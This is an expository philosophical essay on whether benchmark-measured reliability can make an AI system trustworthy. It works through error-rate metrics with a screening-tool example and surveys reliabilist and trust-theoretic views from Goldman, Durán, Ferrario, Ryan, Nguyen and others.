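# Whether measured reliability can make an AI system trustworthy, and the human standards inside accuracy benchmarks

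## Trust, reliance and error rates

Governments, standards bodies and companies commonly use "trustworthy AI" to mean artificial intelligence that people can properly depend on. Much of the evidence that a system deserves the name comes from tests, in which developers run it on cases whose answers they already have and report how often it was right. Some philosophers and engineers think a good enough score on such tests is all that trustworthiness can sensibly mean for a machine. Others think trust requires something no score measures, or that the scores themselves depend on unstated human standards.

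The phrase "trustworthy AI" is common in large part because of the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI wrote the guidelines after collecting more than 500 comments on a first draft. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements for it: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. Accuracy and reliability appear under only one of these, technical robustness and safety, which also includes a fallback plan for when something goes wrong. In July 2020 the group turned the requirements into a checklist that developers can use to assess their own systems.

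The group never defined trustworthiness. In *Trustworthy AI*, the philosophers Rathkopf and Heinrichs complain that the group listed ways of promoting trustworthiness but left readers to intuit what it is, and that it never settled what people should trust. In one passage the group wrote that trust concerns both the technology's "inherent properties" and "the qualities of the socio-technical systems" around it, meaning roughly the people and institutions that build, deploy and regulate the technology. Rathkopf and Heinrichs compare this to assuming that trust in a prison system is the same as trust in a prisoner. The comparison is a good one, because a prison system can deserve trust for how it copes with untrustworthy prisoners. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, summarises a 2020 analysis by the philosopher Mark Ryan, who found that the guidelines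 offer three candidates for what to trust: the technology, the people and organisations behind it, and the whole arrangement of both.

Other guidelines are no clearer. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, read roughly 100 of them and found no principle that all of them connected with trustworthiness. Transparency, safety, privacy and fairness came up often, and in health care the criteria included a system's success rate. She concluded that "trustworthiness" had become an umbrella term for everything people consider good, with little guidance on what to do when two good things conflict.

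Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the European group, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in a 2019 opinion piece, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. He argued that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and added that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI would behave unethically to greater effect. The second point is more useful because it describes a system that works exactly as its owner intends and that the people it affects have every reason to fear. They cannot judge from a high score alone whether to welcome it. The point leaves open whether "trustworthy" could still have a modest, respectable sense when applied to a tool.

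### Reliance and trust

Reliance and trust are different, though people use the words interchangeably in everyday speech. Reliance means acting on the expectation that something will perform, with no assumption about its motives. People rely on a bus because it usually comes on time. Trust is reliance plus something more, which Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, call the "extra factor". Philosophers disagree about what it is, and candidates include goodwill, commitment and responsibility. In Durán and Pozzi's example, patients rely on a physician's training to produce correct diagnoses, but they also expect her to act in their interest and would think she had wronged them if she did not.

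The difference between trust and reliance is clearest when things go wrong. A driver whose car fails to start is disappointed, but it would be odd for him to demand an apology from the car. Someone whose friend gives away a secret feels betrayed and is owed an apology. Freiman traces the contrast to the philosopher Annette Baier, who in 1986 treated the possibility of betrayal as a mark of trust. Ten years later, Karen Jones applied this to machines, writing that trusting "is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery".

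Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude towards a person or thing, while trustworthiness is a property of that person or thing, and either can occur without the other. Durán and Pozzi recall Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her, though she did not deserve it. Conversely, prejudice about gender or race can lead people to withhold trust from someone who has earned it. A poll in which most people say they trust an AI system is evidence about those people. Tests of the system can at most establish whether it deserves their trust.

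A defender of testing can answer Metzinger and Jones by dropping the extra factor. On this reading, calling an AI system trustworthy means only that its outputs give people good reason to believe them, and tests measure how good that reason is. Rathkopf and Heinrichs set out this reading carefully before arguing against it. Ryan advises people who mean reliability to say "reliable AI" instead. Freiman doubts that the phrase "trustworthy AI" will go away.

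The label "trustworthy" matters because people may take it to mean more than a test score. A patient who hears a hospital call its diagnostic tool trustworthy may well suppose that somebody has looked after her interests, and a test score does not assure her of that. Whether measured reliability alone can make a system trustworthy depends partly on what the tests measure.

### How testers arrive at an error rate

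To measure how often an AI system makes mistakes, testers choose a set of cases, run the system on them, compare each output with an answer key, and count the mismatches. The answer key is whatever the testers treat as correct, such as a diagnosis attached to a scan, a reference solution to a mathematics problem, a set of software tests, or a grading rubric. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. Accuracy is the share of outputs that match the key, and the error rate is the remainder.

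The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not publish draft advice on benchmark testing of AI systems until January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the work into setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It notes that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's older risk framework, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which the agency is now revising, uses an international standard's definition of accuracy as closeness to "the true values or the values accepted as being true". Most practical testing falls under the second half of that definition, because a tester can compare an output only with an answer that somebody has already accepted.

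Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, use a spam filter to explain why accuracy on old cases can indicate accuracy on new ones. Machine learning produces a function *f* that takes an email *X* and returns a label, "spam" or "not spam". Its accuracy is the probability that *f*(*X*) equals the correct label *Y* for an email drawn at random from some source. Nobody can observe that probability directly. But if testers draw *N* labelled emails at random from the same source, the fraction that *f* gets right is an unbiased estimate of it, meaning one that is neither too high nor too low on average. The larger *N* is, the smaller the chance that the estimate is far off.

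A filter's test error rate predicts its error rate on future emails only if two conditions hold. First, the testers must not have used the test emails to build or select the filter, because a filter tuned on those emails will tend to do better on them than on new ones. Developers therefore split their data, train on one part, and keep the other for the final test. Second, the future emails must come from the same source as the test emails, and outside the laboratory this condition often fails. Grote and colleagues mention the COVID-19 virus, which mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. They also describe models that classified diseases from annotations in the margins of medical images, which works only as long as the annotations keep appearing in the same way.

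Robustness is how well performance holds up when the inputs change. A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies which changes it covers and how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. Grote and colleagues note that the acceptable loss depends on how serious errors are in the field concerned. Even when the inputs come from the same source, a benchmark score can measure two different things. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two language models may differ clearly on the first measure but not on the second.

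### One screening tool, several error rates

Suppose a hospital tests an AI screening tool on 1,000 people, of whom 20 have the disease. The tool flags 18 of the ill people and 49 of the healthy ones.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The 18 ill people the tool flagged are true positives (TP), and the 931 healthy people it didn't flag are true negatives (TN). The 49 healthy people it flagged are false positives (FP), and the 2 ill people it missed are false negatives (FN). The tool sorted 949 people correctly, so its accuracy is 94.9%, but only 18 of the 67 people it flagged are ill.

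The two figures are consistent because they have different denominators. Palermos (2023), in *Dimensional Reliabilism*, observes that philosophers usually call a process reliable when it yields many more true beliefs than false ones, and that this definition fits at least four different ratios. This table lists the four ratios under the row for accuracy.

| Measure | Share it gives | Calculation | Result |
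|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All people whom the tool sorts correctly | (TP + TN) / everyone = 949/1,000 | 94.9% |
| Precision | Flagged people who are ill | TP / (TP + FP) = 18/67 | 26.9% |
| Negative predictive value | Unflagged people who are healthy | TN / (TN + FN) = 931/933 | 99.8% |
| Recall | Ill people whom the tool flags | TP / (TP + FN) = 18/20 | 90% |
| Specificity | Healthy people whom the tool leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) = 931/980 | 95% |

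Which ratio matters depends on what someone wants to know. Palermos imagines an art collector who wants to be sure that a painting is a Picasso before she buys it. She needs high precision, and it does not matter if her method misses other Picassos. If she wants to buy every Picasso there is, she needs high recall as well. In the hospital, a woman whom the tool has just flagged wants to know the precision. A precision of 27% should worry her, since her chance of being ill was 2% before the test, but it is a much better reason for a second test than for treatment. The doctor running the screening programme may care more about the two patients the tool missed.

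Accuracy can even rank a useless tool above a useful one. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about all 980 healthy people and score 98%, three points better than the tool in the table, while finding none of the ill. Ranking the two by accuracy treats a missed illness and a false alarm as equally bad. If a missed illness is instead *k* times as bad, flagging nobody does as much harm as 20*k* false alarms, and using the tool does as much as 2*k* + 49. The tool is then the better choice when *k* is greater than 49/18, or about 2.7. Most people would put *k* far higher for a serious disease, but its value depends on a judgement about harm that cannot be derived from the test data.

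Precision and accuracy also depend on the mix of cases. In a specialist clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, the same tool, with the same recall and specificity, would flag 450 ill people and 25 healthy ones. Precision would rise from 27% to about 95%, while accuracy would fall from 94.9% to 92.5%. A manager who watched only accuracy would conclude that the tool had become slightly worse, even though its flags were much more likely to be correct.

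The figures are also based on different amounts of evidence. The accuracy figure comes from 1,000 people, and a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 93% to 96%. Recall comes from the 20 who were ill, and its interval runs from about 70% to 97%. Recall is therefore the least certain figure, although it is probably the one the hospital cares about most. This is common wherever the important cases are rare.

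Many systems also attach a probability to each answer. A system is well calibrated if these probabilities match what happens, so that about 80% of the cases it gives an 80% probability turn out as predicted. If the screening tool attached one probability to all 67 flags, the calibrated figure would be 27%. A tool that attached 95% instead would be just as accurate but badly misleading. Calibration alone is not enough either, because a tool that gave each of the 1,000 people a 2% chance of illness would be perfectly calibrated over the group but would not help anyone find the 20 who are ill.

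Before anyone can call this tool reliable, then, someone must decide which errors count and how heavily. The standard that NIST follows defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required", without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, which leaves that decision open. NIST also advises using human judgement to choose the metrics and the threshold values. It treats being "valid and reliable" as necessary for trustworthiness, but as only one of several characteristics. In the rest of this discussion, "reliability" means only how often a system gives correct outputs over a stated range of cases.

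Philosophers and engineers disagree about how far reliability in this sense makes a system trustworthy. Computational reliabilists hold that people can be justified in believing a computer's output when the process that produced it is reliable, even if its workings are hidden. Many philosophers of trust reply that trustworthiness requires something more than reliability, such as goodwill or a commitment that the trusted party can honour or break. Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that anyone who merely counts errors assumes that machines err as people do. They say machines can also make strange errors, which would strike a person as radically wrong and which result from changes to the input that people do not notice or think irrelevant. A separate objection is that people produce the correct answers in a benchmark, so a system's score measures its agreement with standards that particular people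 set.

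## The view that measured reliability is enough

People rely on thermometers, calculators and their own eyesight, though few could explain how any of them works. They still seem to have good reason to believe what they read or see, because these sources are usually right. Philosophers who defend belief in AI outputs on the same grounds draw mainly on Alvin Goldman's 1979 theory of human belief.

### Goldman's process reliabilism

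In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposed that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Philosophers call this view process reliabilism. Goldman wanted to explain why people count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified. Beliefs seem justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which are generally right, and unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning or hasty generalisation, which go wrong much of the time.

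The theory fits the fact that justification comes in degrees. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing she saw one than someone who glimpses it in the far distance. Goldman's explanation is that people make more mistakes with distant glimpses. He gave no exact threshold for justification but clearly said perfect reliability isn't required, so a justified belief can be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the share of true beliefs must presumably be well above half.

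Goldman also denied that people must be able to defend a belief for it to be justified. Someone may have learned a fact from excellent evidence and since forgotten the evidence. In his view, her belief is still justified, even though she can't say why. This makes the theory attractive to people who work with AI systems that nobody fully understands. If Goldman is right, a person can be justified in believing a system's answer even when nobody can explain it.

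Good reasoning from false premises often ends in a false conclusion, just as a program that calculates correctly from bad data often gives a wrong answer. He therefore asked only that reasoning be "conditionally" reliable, which means that its conclusions are mostly true when its premises are. He also required the premises to be justified.

Goldman left it vague whether a "tendency" to produce true beliefs means how often the process is right in the long run or how often it would be right in other realistic circumstances. A test measures only how often a system was right on the cases tried. It is also hard to decide how broadly to describe the process, and therefore which cases to count. Buijsman discusses this problem for machine learning.

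### Computations that nobody can check

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, applied Goldman's theory to computer simulations. They were answering a sceptical worry drawn from the work of the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Humphreys called a process "epistemically opaque" to a person who does not know every element of it that bears on whether to believe the result. A mathematician can check every step of a proof in a finite time, but no human being could check every step of a large simulation. If justified belief required such a check, scientists would not be justified in believing most of their computed results.

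Durán and Formanek reply that scientists don't need to survey the steps. They define a belief about a simulation's results as justified if it comes from a reliable simulation, meaning one that yields trustworthy results most of the time. This is the core of computational reliabilism, and they illustrate it with Goldman's example of an espresso machine. An unreliable machine can make a good cup by luck, but the next cup is more likely to be good if the machine is reliable.

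Since nobody can establish a simulation's reliability by reading through the computation, the evidence has to come from outside it. Durán and Formanek name four sources. One is verification and validation, in which engineers verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate it by comparing its results with measurements of the real thing. Another is robustness analysis, in which researchers build several models with different structures, rather than changing the inputs to one model, and check whether they all predict the same thing. For example, Ajelli and colleagues compared two epidemic simulations that started from the same conditions. One represented the Italian population person by person, and the other used populations linked by travel. The remaining sources are the history of which methods have succeeded or failed, and expert knowledge.

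Durán and Formanek think expert knowledge is a weak source on its own, because experts can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger, because both rest on mathematics. They offer no way to measure how much each source contributes.

Of the four sources, only validation looks much like the benchmark tests that AI developers run. Computational reliabilists therefore never relied on error counts alone as evidence. Still, in the 2018 version the other sources can all be read as evidence that the simulation's results are mostly right. Someone with a large, well-chosen set of test results could reasonably ask why she needed anything else.

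### The clairvoyant

The classic objection to Goldman's theory comes from Laurence BonJour, who in 1980 imagined a man called Norman with perfectly reliable clairvoyance. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of such a power, or for or against his having it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. BonJour thought that Norman was not justified in believing this, although a reliable process had produced the belief.

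Suppose a doctor finds an unlabelled program on a hospital computer and starts believing its diagnoses. The program is right 95% of the time, but nobody has told her this and she hasn't checked. Her patients are lucky that it is accurate, but most people would still call her reckless.

Goldman had already considered a related case in 1979. Jones's parents tell him, falsely, that he had amnesia when he was seven and that almost all his memories of that age are mistaken. He has excellent reason to believe them, but he keeps believing his memories, which are accurate. Goldman agreed that these beliefs are not justified, and he added a condition to his theory. Roughly, a belief is justified only if the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led him to give it up. Jones fails this condition because he ignores good evidence against his memories.

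Norman is harder to deal with because he has no such evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several replies:

- Goldman suggested in 1986 that something does defeat Norman's belief after all.
- Goldman later proposed that people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable. They judge Norman unjustified because clairvoyance resembles the suspect powers on their disapproved list.
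- Jack Lyons argued that a belief formed without inference is justified only if it comes from a system that develops through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight does. Norman's power seems to have come from nowhere.

Lyons's reply doesn't help much with AI, because a diagnostic program is not one of the doctor's senses. The idea of lists is more promising, because testing a program is a sensible way to get it onto the approved list. But although this idea explains why people would call the doctor unjustified, it doesn't settle whether they would be right.

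Durán and Formanek have a reply that suits computers better. They hold that a researcher may believe a simulation's results without surveying its steps, but must give reasons if she says that a method of checking the simulation is reliable. They mention a well-known model of residential segregation that starts from randomly generated distributions. If the random number generator is faulty, nobody should believe the results, however well the rest of the program works. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. In the unpublished draft *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán adds that he does not assume that a machine learning system is reliable, and he says the task is to find out which indicators show that it is.

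Read literally, the 2018 definition still covers the doctor with the unlabelled program, since it requires reasons only from people who vouch for a method of checking. The obvious fix is to require that she, or somebody she has good reason to rely on, has tested the program. Defenders of AI testing can accept this requirement, but it changes the theory, because reliability that nobody has measured no longer justifies the user's belief.

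The measurement also has to be independent of the thing measured. Jonathan Vogel illustrated this in 2000 with Roxanne, a driver who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full, and therefore that the gauge was right again. After many such readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank. A developer who graded a model's answers against its own earlier answers would learn about as little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that reliabilists are not the only philosophers with this problem, but the problem is still a good reason for testers to get their answer key from a source other than the model.

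### How confident a user should be

Users rarely see an AI system as simply trustworthy or untrustworthy. In *Through the Sands of Time*, Ferrario therefore asks when a person's degree of confidence, or credence, in a system's trustworthiness is justified. He developed the account further in a 2024 journal article, *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*.

Ferrario first argues that computational reliabilism is circular. Its defenders describe a reliable AI system as one that tends to make predictions worthy of trust, then use its reliability to explain why people may believe its predictions are trustworthy. To avoid the circularity, they would have to define trustworthiness separately, and he says they have not.

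His own account distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness, which developers measure while designing it, from the trustworthiness that a user perceives at a given moment. The user's credence is justified if and only if she reached it by a method that tends to make perceived trustworthiness match actual trustworthiness. Suppose a system's actual trustworthiness is 0.8, and two doctors each rate it at 0.8. The first compared its past advice with what happened to the patients. The second read a sales brochure from a company that rates all its products at 0.8. Their credences are equally accurate, but only the first doctor's is justified, assuming that her method generally works.

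This is an improvement because it applies the demand for reliability to the user's way of judging the machine as well as to the machine. It would handle the case of the doctor who found the unlabelled program, since believing whatever appears on a hospital computer is an unreliable way to judge it. But as Ferrario says, nobody generally knows a system's actual trustworthiness once it is in use, so users have nothing current to compare their confidence with unless someone keeps measuring. The account also works equally well whether "actual trustworthiness" means accuracy or something richer, so a person could accept all of it and still deny that measured reliability is enough.

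### Durán's three types of indicator

Humphreys objected that the seriousness of errors matters as well as their number. Schmidt and Blatt, in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, called computational reliabilism a good starting point but unsatisfactory. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory from simulations to machine learning, and has replied to Humphreys elsewhere.

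Durán thinks that the justification for believing an algorithm's output can come from outside the algorithm. His opponents think that users need transparency, meaning some account of how the algorithm reached its output. A program called LIME, for example, can show that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards a prediction of flu. On Durán's definition, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and to achieve this its developers must have specified, coded and maintained it with the help of "reliability indicators". He sorts these into three types.

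**Technical performance** includes accuracy, error rates, benchmark results, data handling and how well a system works in a new domain. It also includes failures, such as those of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose poorly tested software gave patients overdoses. The machine also had cryptic error messages and no backup safety mechanism, and Durán treats all of these faults as signs of unreliability.

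**Scientific practice** concerns how far a system draws on established concepts, theories and expertise. Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that researchers used early in the COVID-19 pandemic to look for existing drugs that might help. It combined biomedical data with a graph of known relations between genes, diseases and drugs, and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Durán imagines a twin system that recommends a drug by data analysis alone, with none of this biology built in. He thinks researchers would have less reason to believe the twin's recommendation, at least until they had related it to what they knew about the disease and run clinical trials.

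**Acceptance by communities** comes through testing, replication and debate. After the BenevolentAI team announced its result, Favalli and colleagues warned that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against other viruses, which would be especially dangerous for patients with poor immunity. The team accepted the limits, research continued, and further laboratory tests supported the original suggestion. In Durán's view, this debate helped settle how much evidence the claim needed and which errors people could tolerate.

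He says that good technical performance is necessary but not sufficient, and that the same is true of scientific practice. One of his examples is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, which was statistically accurate. Physicians still considered it unreliable, because they had assumed it predicted what would happen if everyone received the same care, when its predictions actually reflected differences in the care patients received. Using it to decide which patients needed less care would have been a dangerous mistake.

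The broader theory is more realistic about how scientists accept a tool, but it is harder to apply. Durán concedes that indicators can conflict, that their weight varies with the context, and that he has no full account of how to rank them. Community acceptance looks like the weakest of the three indicators. A community's approval is about as good a reason to trust a tool as the tests and arguments behind it, and communities sometimes accept bad tools and reject good ones.

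### The network that classified faces

Durán argues against relying on accuracy alone, using the example of a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They gave it more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people with no criminal convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted by the police. The network picked out features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, and sorted the faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal".

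Wu and Zhang reported a score of 0.954, which Durán describes as correct classification about 95% of the time. The score is actually the area under a curve that plots true positives against false positives, not the share of correct answers. It equals the chance that the network rates a random photograph from the "criminal" group as more criminal than a random one from the other group. Either way, the network had clearly found some difference between the two sets of pictures. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained it again, its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. They also said they had allowed for lighting, camera angle and clothing.

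Durán argues that no one is justified in believing that a person is a criminal on this basis, however accurate the network is. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and researchers study the causes of crime through psychology and social science, but the network used none of this. He compares it with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. He adds that developers can manufacture high accuracy by choosing their data and settings carefully.

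He is surely right about the network, but someone who only counts errors could also reject it. About 40% of the photographs came from the "criminal" group, a far higher share than police would meet in the street, and precision depends on that share, as it did for the hospital screening tool. If the network classified 95% of each group correctly, and one person in 100 was wanted or had a conviction, about five in six of the people it flagged would be neither wanted nor convicted. Durán also doubts that the network would be as accurate on a larger and more varied set of faces.

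His point would hold even if a network stayed accurate among everyone it was used on. It might then be reasonable to believe that a flagged person probably had a conviction. It would still be a mistake to infer that her face revealed a criminal character, because the labels recorded only convictions and warrants. A score therefore supports belief only in what the labels recorded, and people easily read more into it.

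Durán's verdict also seems to conflict with his own definition. If a reliable algorithm is one whose outputs are mostly true, and the labels are correct, a network that is right 95% of the time should qualify. He can avoid this conclusion because he uses "true" broadly, to cover outputs that have scientific value or represent something real, so his standard of reliability requires more than a high rate of correct outputs. In the preprint, he writes that reliability under his theory is "not exclusively assessed based on high predictive accuracy". In the published chapter, *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026), he drops "exclusively" but still lists accuracy among the technical indicators. On either wording, Durán, the leading computational reliabilist, does not think that counting errors is enough.

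### Reliability scores in place of moral trust

Among philosophers, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) come closest to the view that measured reliability is enough to make an AI system trustworthy. In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, they argue that AI cannot be morally trustworthy and doesn't need to be, because it is enough to make it reliable and tell people how reliable it is. They would reserve the word "trustworthy" for something more than "reliable". They therefore hold that a good score gives users what they need without trust, not that it makes a system trustworthy.

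Trusting someone, in their sense, means expecting her to do the right thing for the right reasons. They argue that current AI systems cannot act for moral reasons because the systems neither understand moral norms nor are motivated by them. They also claim that giving systems this ability would not help. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which gives each call reporting possible child mistreatment a score out of 20 that predicts the long-term likelihood that child welfare services will be involved. Above a certain threshold an investigation is mandatory, and below it a human screener decides whether to investigate.

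To know when to follow the score and when to depart from it, the screener needs a sign of how likely the score is to be right. Dorsch and Deroy ask what would happen if a perfectly moral person took the tool's place. The screener could not tell from her goodness whether a particular score was accurate, since a good person can be bad at predicting risk. It would not help much either if the tool reported that fear, rather than sadness, lay behind its score.

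On this view, moral trust is still useful among people. Someone might let her partner cut her hair even though he has never cut hair before, because she knows he will be careful for her sake. His good character makes up for his lack of a track record. A well-tested AI system already has a track record, so on this view people don't need moral trust to rely on it.

They therefore propose that the tool give a second score, for its own reliability. A screener would treat a rating of 18 out of 20 differently if the tool were 80% confident in it rather than 20%. They cite Zhang and colleagues (2020), who found that such scores helped people adjust how much they relied on an AI system. They also cite Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), who, they say, found that well-calibrated scores made people more inclined to believe an AI system's predictions. These findings about how people respond to scores are encouraging,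 but neither shows that screeners would make better decisions about children.

Dorsch and Deroy recommend the F1-score, which combines precision and recall into one number, and treat it as a measure of the system's confidence. But an F1-score describes performance over a whole set of test cases. For the hospital screening tool discussed earlier, it would be 2 × 18 / (2 × 18 + 49 + 2), or about 0.41, for every patient, so it could not help a doctor tell a correct flag from a false one. She would need a well-calibrated probability for each patient. Dorsch and Deroy note that some methods, including the one behind the Allegheny tool, do produce probabilities, and their argument is much stronger if it rests on those.

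Even then they limit their claim in two ways. It covers only machine learning systems trained on data with a "ground truth", or answer key. In the Allegheny case, the tool predicts whether child welfare services will become involved, not whether a child is in danger. They also want systems to explain their reliability scores. The tool might report, for instance, that it would be only 20% confident in a rating of 18 if a parent had no recent charge for substance abuse. Screeners have asked for explanations like this, which an error rate alone does not provide.

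## The view that trustworthiness requires more than reliability

Many philosophers think something can be extremely reliable and still not be trustworthy. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him well, but only because he is afraid of legal penalties. He has never treated them badly, and they can reasonably predict that he won't. If they knew why, though, they would hardly call him trustworthy.

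The employer has no lapses to count, but his reasons for acting as he does are a problem. Philosophers who think of trust as reliance plus an extra factor disagree about whether that factor involves reasons and, if so, which reasons are sufficient.

### Goodwill, responsiveness and commitment

Annette Baier thought the extra factor was goodwill. On her account, people who trust someone count on that person's goodwill towards them, and feel betrayed when they discover there is none.

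Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism, without expecting goodwill. According to Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, most philosophers of trust have since dropped Baier's emphasis on goodwill. Karen Jones, who once defended a version of Baier's view, later proposed responsiveness instead. In Jones's sense, a trustworthy person treats someone's counting on her to do something as a reason to do it. This fits O'Neill's doctor, who may feel no affection for a patient but still takes his dependence on her seriously. It also explains what is wrong with the employer, who responds only to the penalties.

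For Katherine Hawley, to trust someone is to believe that she has made a commitment and to rely on her to keep it. A trustworthy person is careful about which commitments she takes on and diligent about keeping them. Someone who buys coffee at the same shop every morning is a reliable customer, but he hasn't committed to buying it there, so he doesn't let the owner down if he goes elsewhere. Hawley doesn't ask why people keep their commitments, so her account seems to make Potter's employer trustworthy as long as he keeps his. Some people will think this is a reason to reject her account.

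None of these factors applies easily to a machine. Commitment comes closest, because a company can make promises about what its product will do, but the company is the one that keeps or breaks them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Jones as writing in 1996 that only agents, "natural or artificial", can be trusted. She objected to trusting mere machinery, and her objection would not apply to an artificial system that had a will of its own.

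### Ryan's argument that people can only rely on AI

Ryan sorts theories of trust into three groups. In rational accounts, trust is a prediction based on how someone has behaved. Affective accounts add goodwill, and normative accounts add an expectation about what the other party ought to do. All three involve confidence that the other party will do something, a belief that it is competent to do so, and vulnerability if it fails. Ryan accepts that AI can meet these shared conditions. A passenger in a self-driving car may be confident that it will get her home and right that it drives well, and she is vulnerable if it doesn't.

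Ryan argues that AI cannot meet the conditions for affective or normative trust. Affective trust would require a passenger's dependence to motivate a self-driving car to act well, but nothing matters to a car, even if engineers program it to imitate concern. Normative trust would require the car to be an appropriate target of blame, but Ryan thinks it would be absurd for a manufacturer to deny responsibility for a crash by saying the car had made its own decision.

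That leaves the rational account, which AI satisfies. Ryan says it describes reliance rather than trust, because it would allow the women to trust the sexist employer. He also draws on O'Neill, who observed that competent people with the same evidence should judge someone's reliability similarly, but may still differ about whether to trust him. For example, people who make peace treaties sometimes have to trust former enemies with terrible records.

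These examples show that people often mean more by "trust" than a prediction, but they will not convince someone who thinks prediction is all anybody needs from a machine. Ryan's claim that nothing matters to AI systems is limited to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks. Large language models can do far more, though that alone would not show that they care about anyone.

His more practical worry is that calling AI trustworthy helps companies avoid blame for what they build. That would be a good reason to avoid the word "trustworthy", but he offers no evidence that using it has this effect, and people who call a bridge safe still blame the engineers if it collapses.

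Ryan does not object to trusting the people and organisations behind a system. The philosophers Buechner and Tavani had suggested that people can trust a whole network of humans and software, such as an eBay auction. Ryan replies that eBay's users rely on the software but trust the company. Durán and Pozzi see a problem with placing all the trust in the people behind a system, because the developers of a learning system cannot always foresee what it will do.

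Durán and Pozzi also discuss a compromise by the philosopher Philip Nickel. He says a doctor trusts an AI system when she gives it discretion over some medical question and expects it to work as it should, but its developers have the moral obligation to make it work. Durán and Pozzi doubt whether this is trust in the system rather than in the developers. They also note that everyone they discuss who defends trust in AI still requires the system to be reliable, so both sides agree that reliability is necessary.

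### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen agrees that trust is more than reliance, but he denies that people can trust only agents. An experienced rock climber relies on her rope without wondering whether it will hold, so she can concentrate on the climb. A beginner halfway up the same wall relies on the rope just as much but keeps worrying about it, and Nguyen says that the beginner does not yet trust it. Climbers can train by practising falls until they are bored, by which time they have stopped asking whether the rope will hold.

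He defines trusting X to do P as having "an attitude of not questioning that X will P". Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept that X will do P and to deflect questions about it. A strong enough reason can override either disposition, and both come in degrees. People need this attitude because their attention is limited. Someone who stopped to check each of her memories before acting on it would get very little done.

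Nguyen accepts Baier's view that the possibility of betrayal is a sign of trust, but he thinks objects can betray us too. People who have lived through earthquakes sometimes say that the ground betrayed them. He thinks this is because they had made its steadiness part of how they moved and acted, so its failure was more like the failure of a hand or a memory than the collapse of a bookshelf, which is merely annoying. He doesn't think the ground deserves moral criticism, and he presents this as one kind of trust, alongside the kind people have in each other.

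In this kind of trust, the extra factor is in the person who trusts. A rope needs no goodwill or commitments to deserve a climber's trust. It seems to need only to be very reliable. Nguyen's account therefore gives measured reliability a much larger role in trustworthiness than Baier's or Hawley's does. But it raises the question of when people may stop checking. Nguyen warns against taking up new technologies too readily, and notes that a search engine's workings can change without its users knowing. After such a change, a good test result from last year may no longer describe the current system.

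### Rathkopf and Heinrichs's dilemma

In *Trustworthy AI*, Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that neither trusting AI as one trusts a friend nor trusting it unquestioningly is a sensible goal. Someone who trusts a friend with her car presumes that the friend wants to look after it, and not only for selfish reasons. Some philosophers add that trusting someone makes her more willing to trust in return. Current AI systems can neither care about the car nor return the trust, so the goal of trusting them in this way is incoherent. Unquestioning trust in AI is possible, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs think that encouraging it would be negligent. They are especially worried about systems that classify people, which can reinforce existing social biases if nobody monitors them.

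They consider the reply that society as a whole, rather than each individual, might trust the technology. They answer that a technology worthy of a whole society's trust would also have to be worthy of the trust of at least one person who decides how to use or regulate it, and nobody in that position has a right to ignore it. They would like most people to be able to forget about AI regulation, but those people would then be trusting the regulators rather than the technology.

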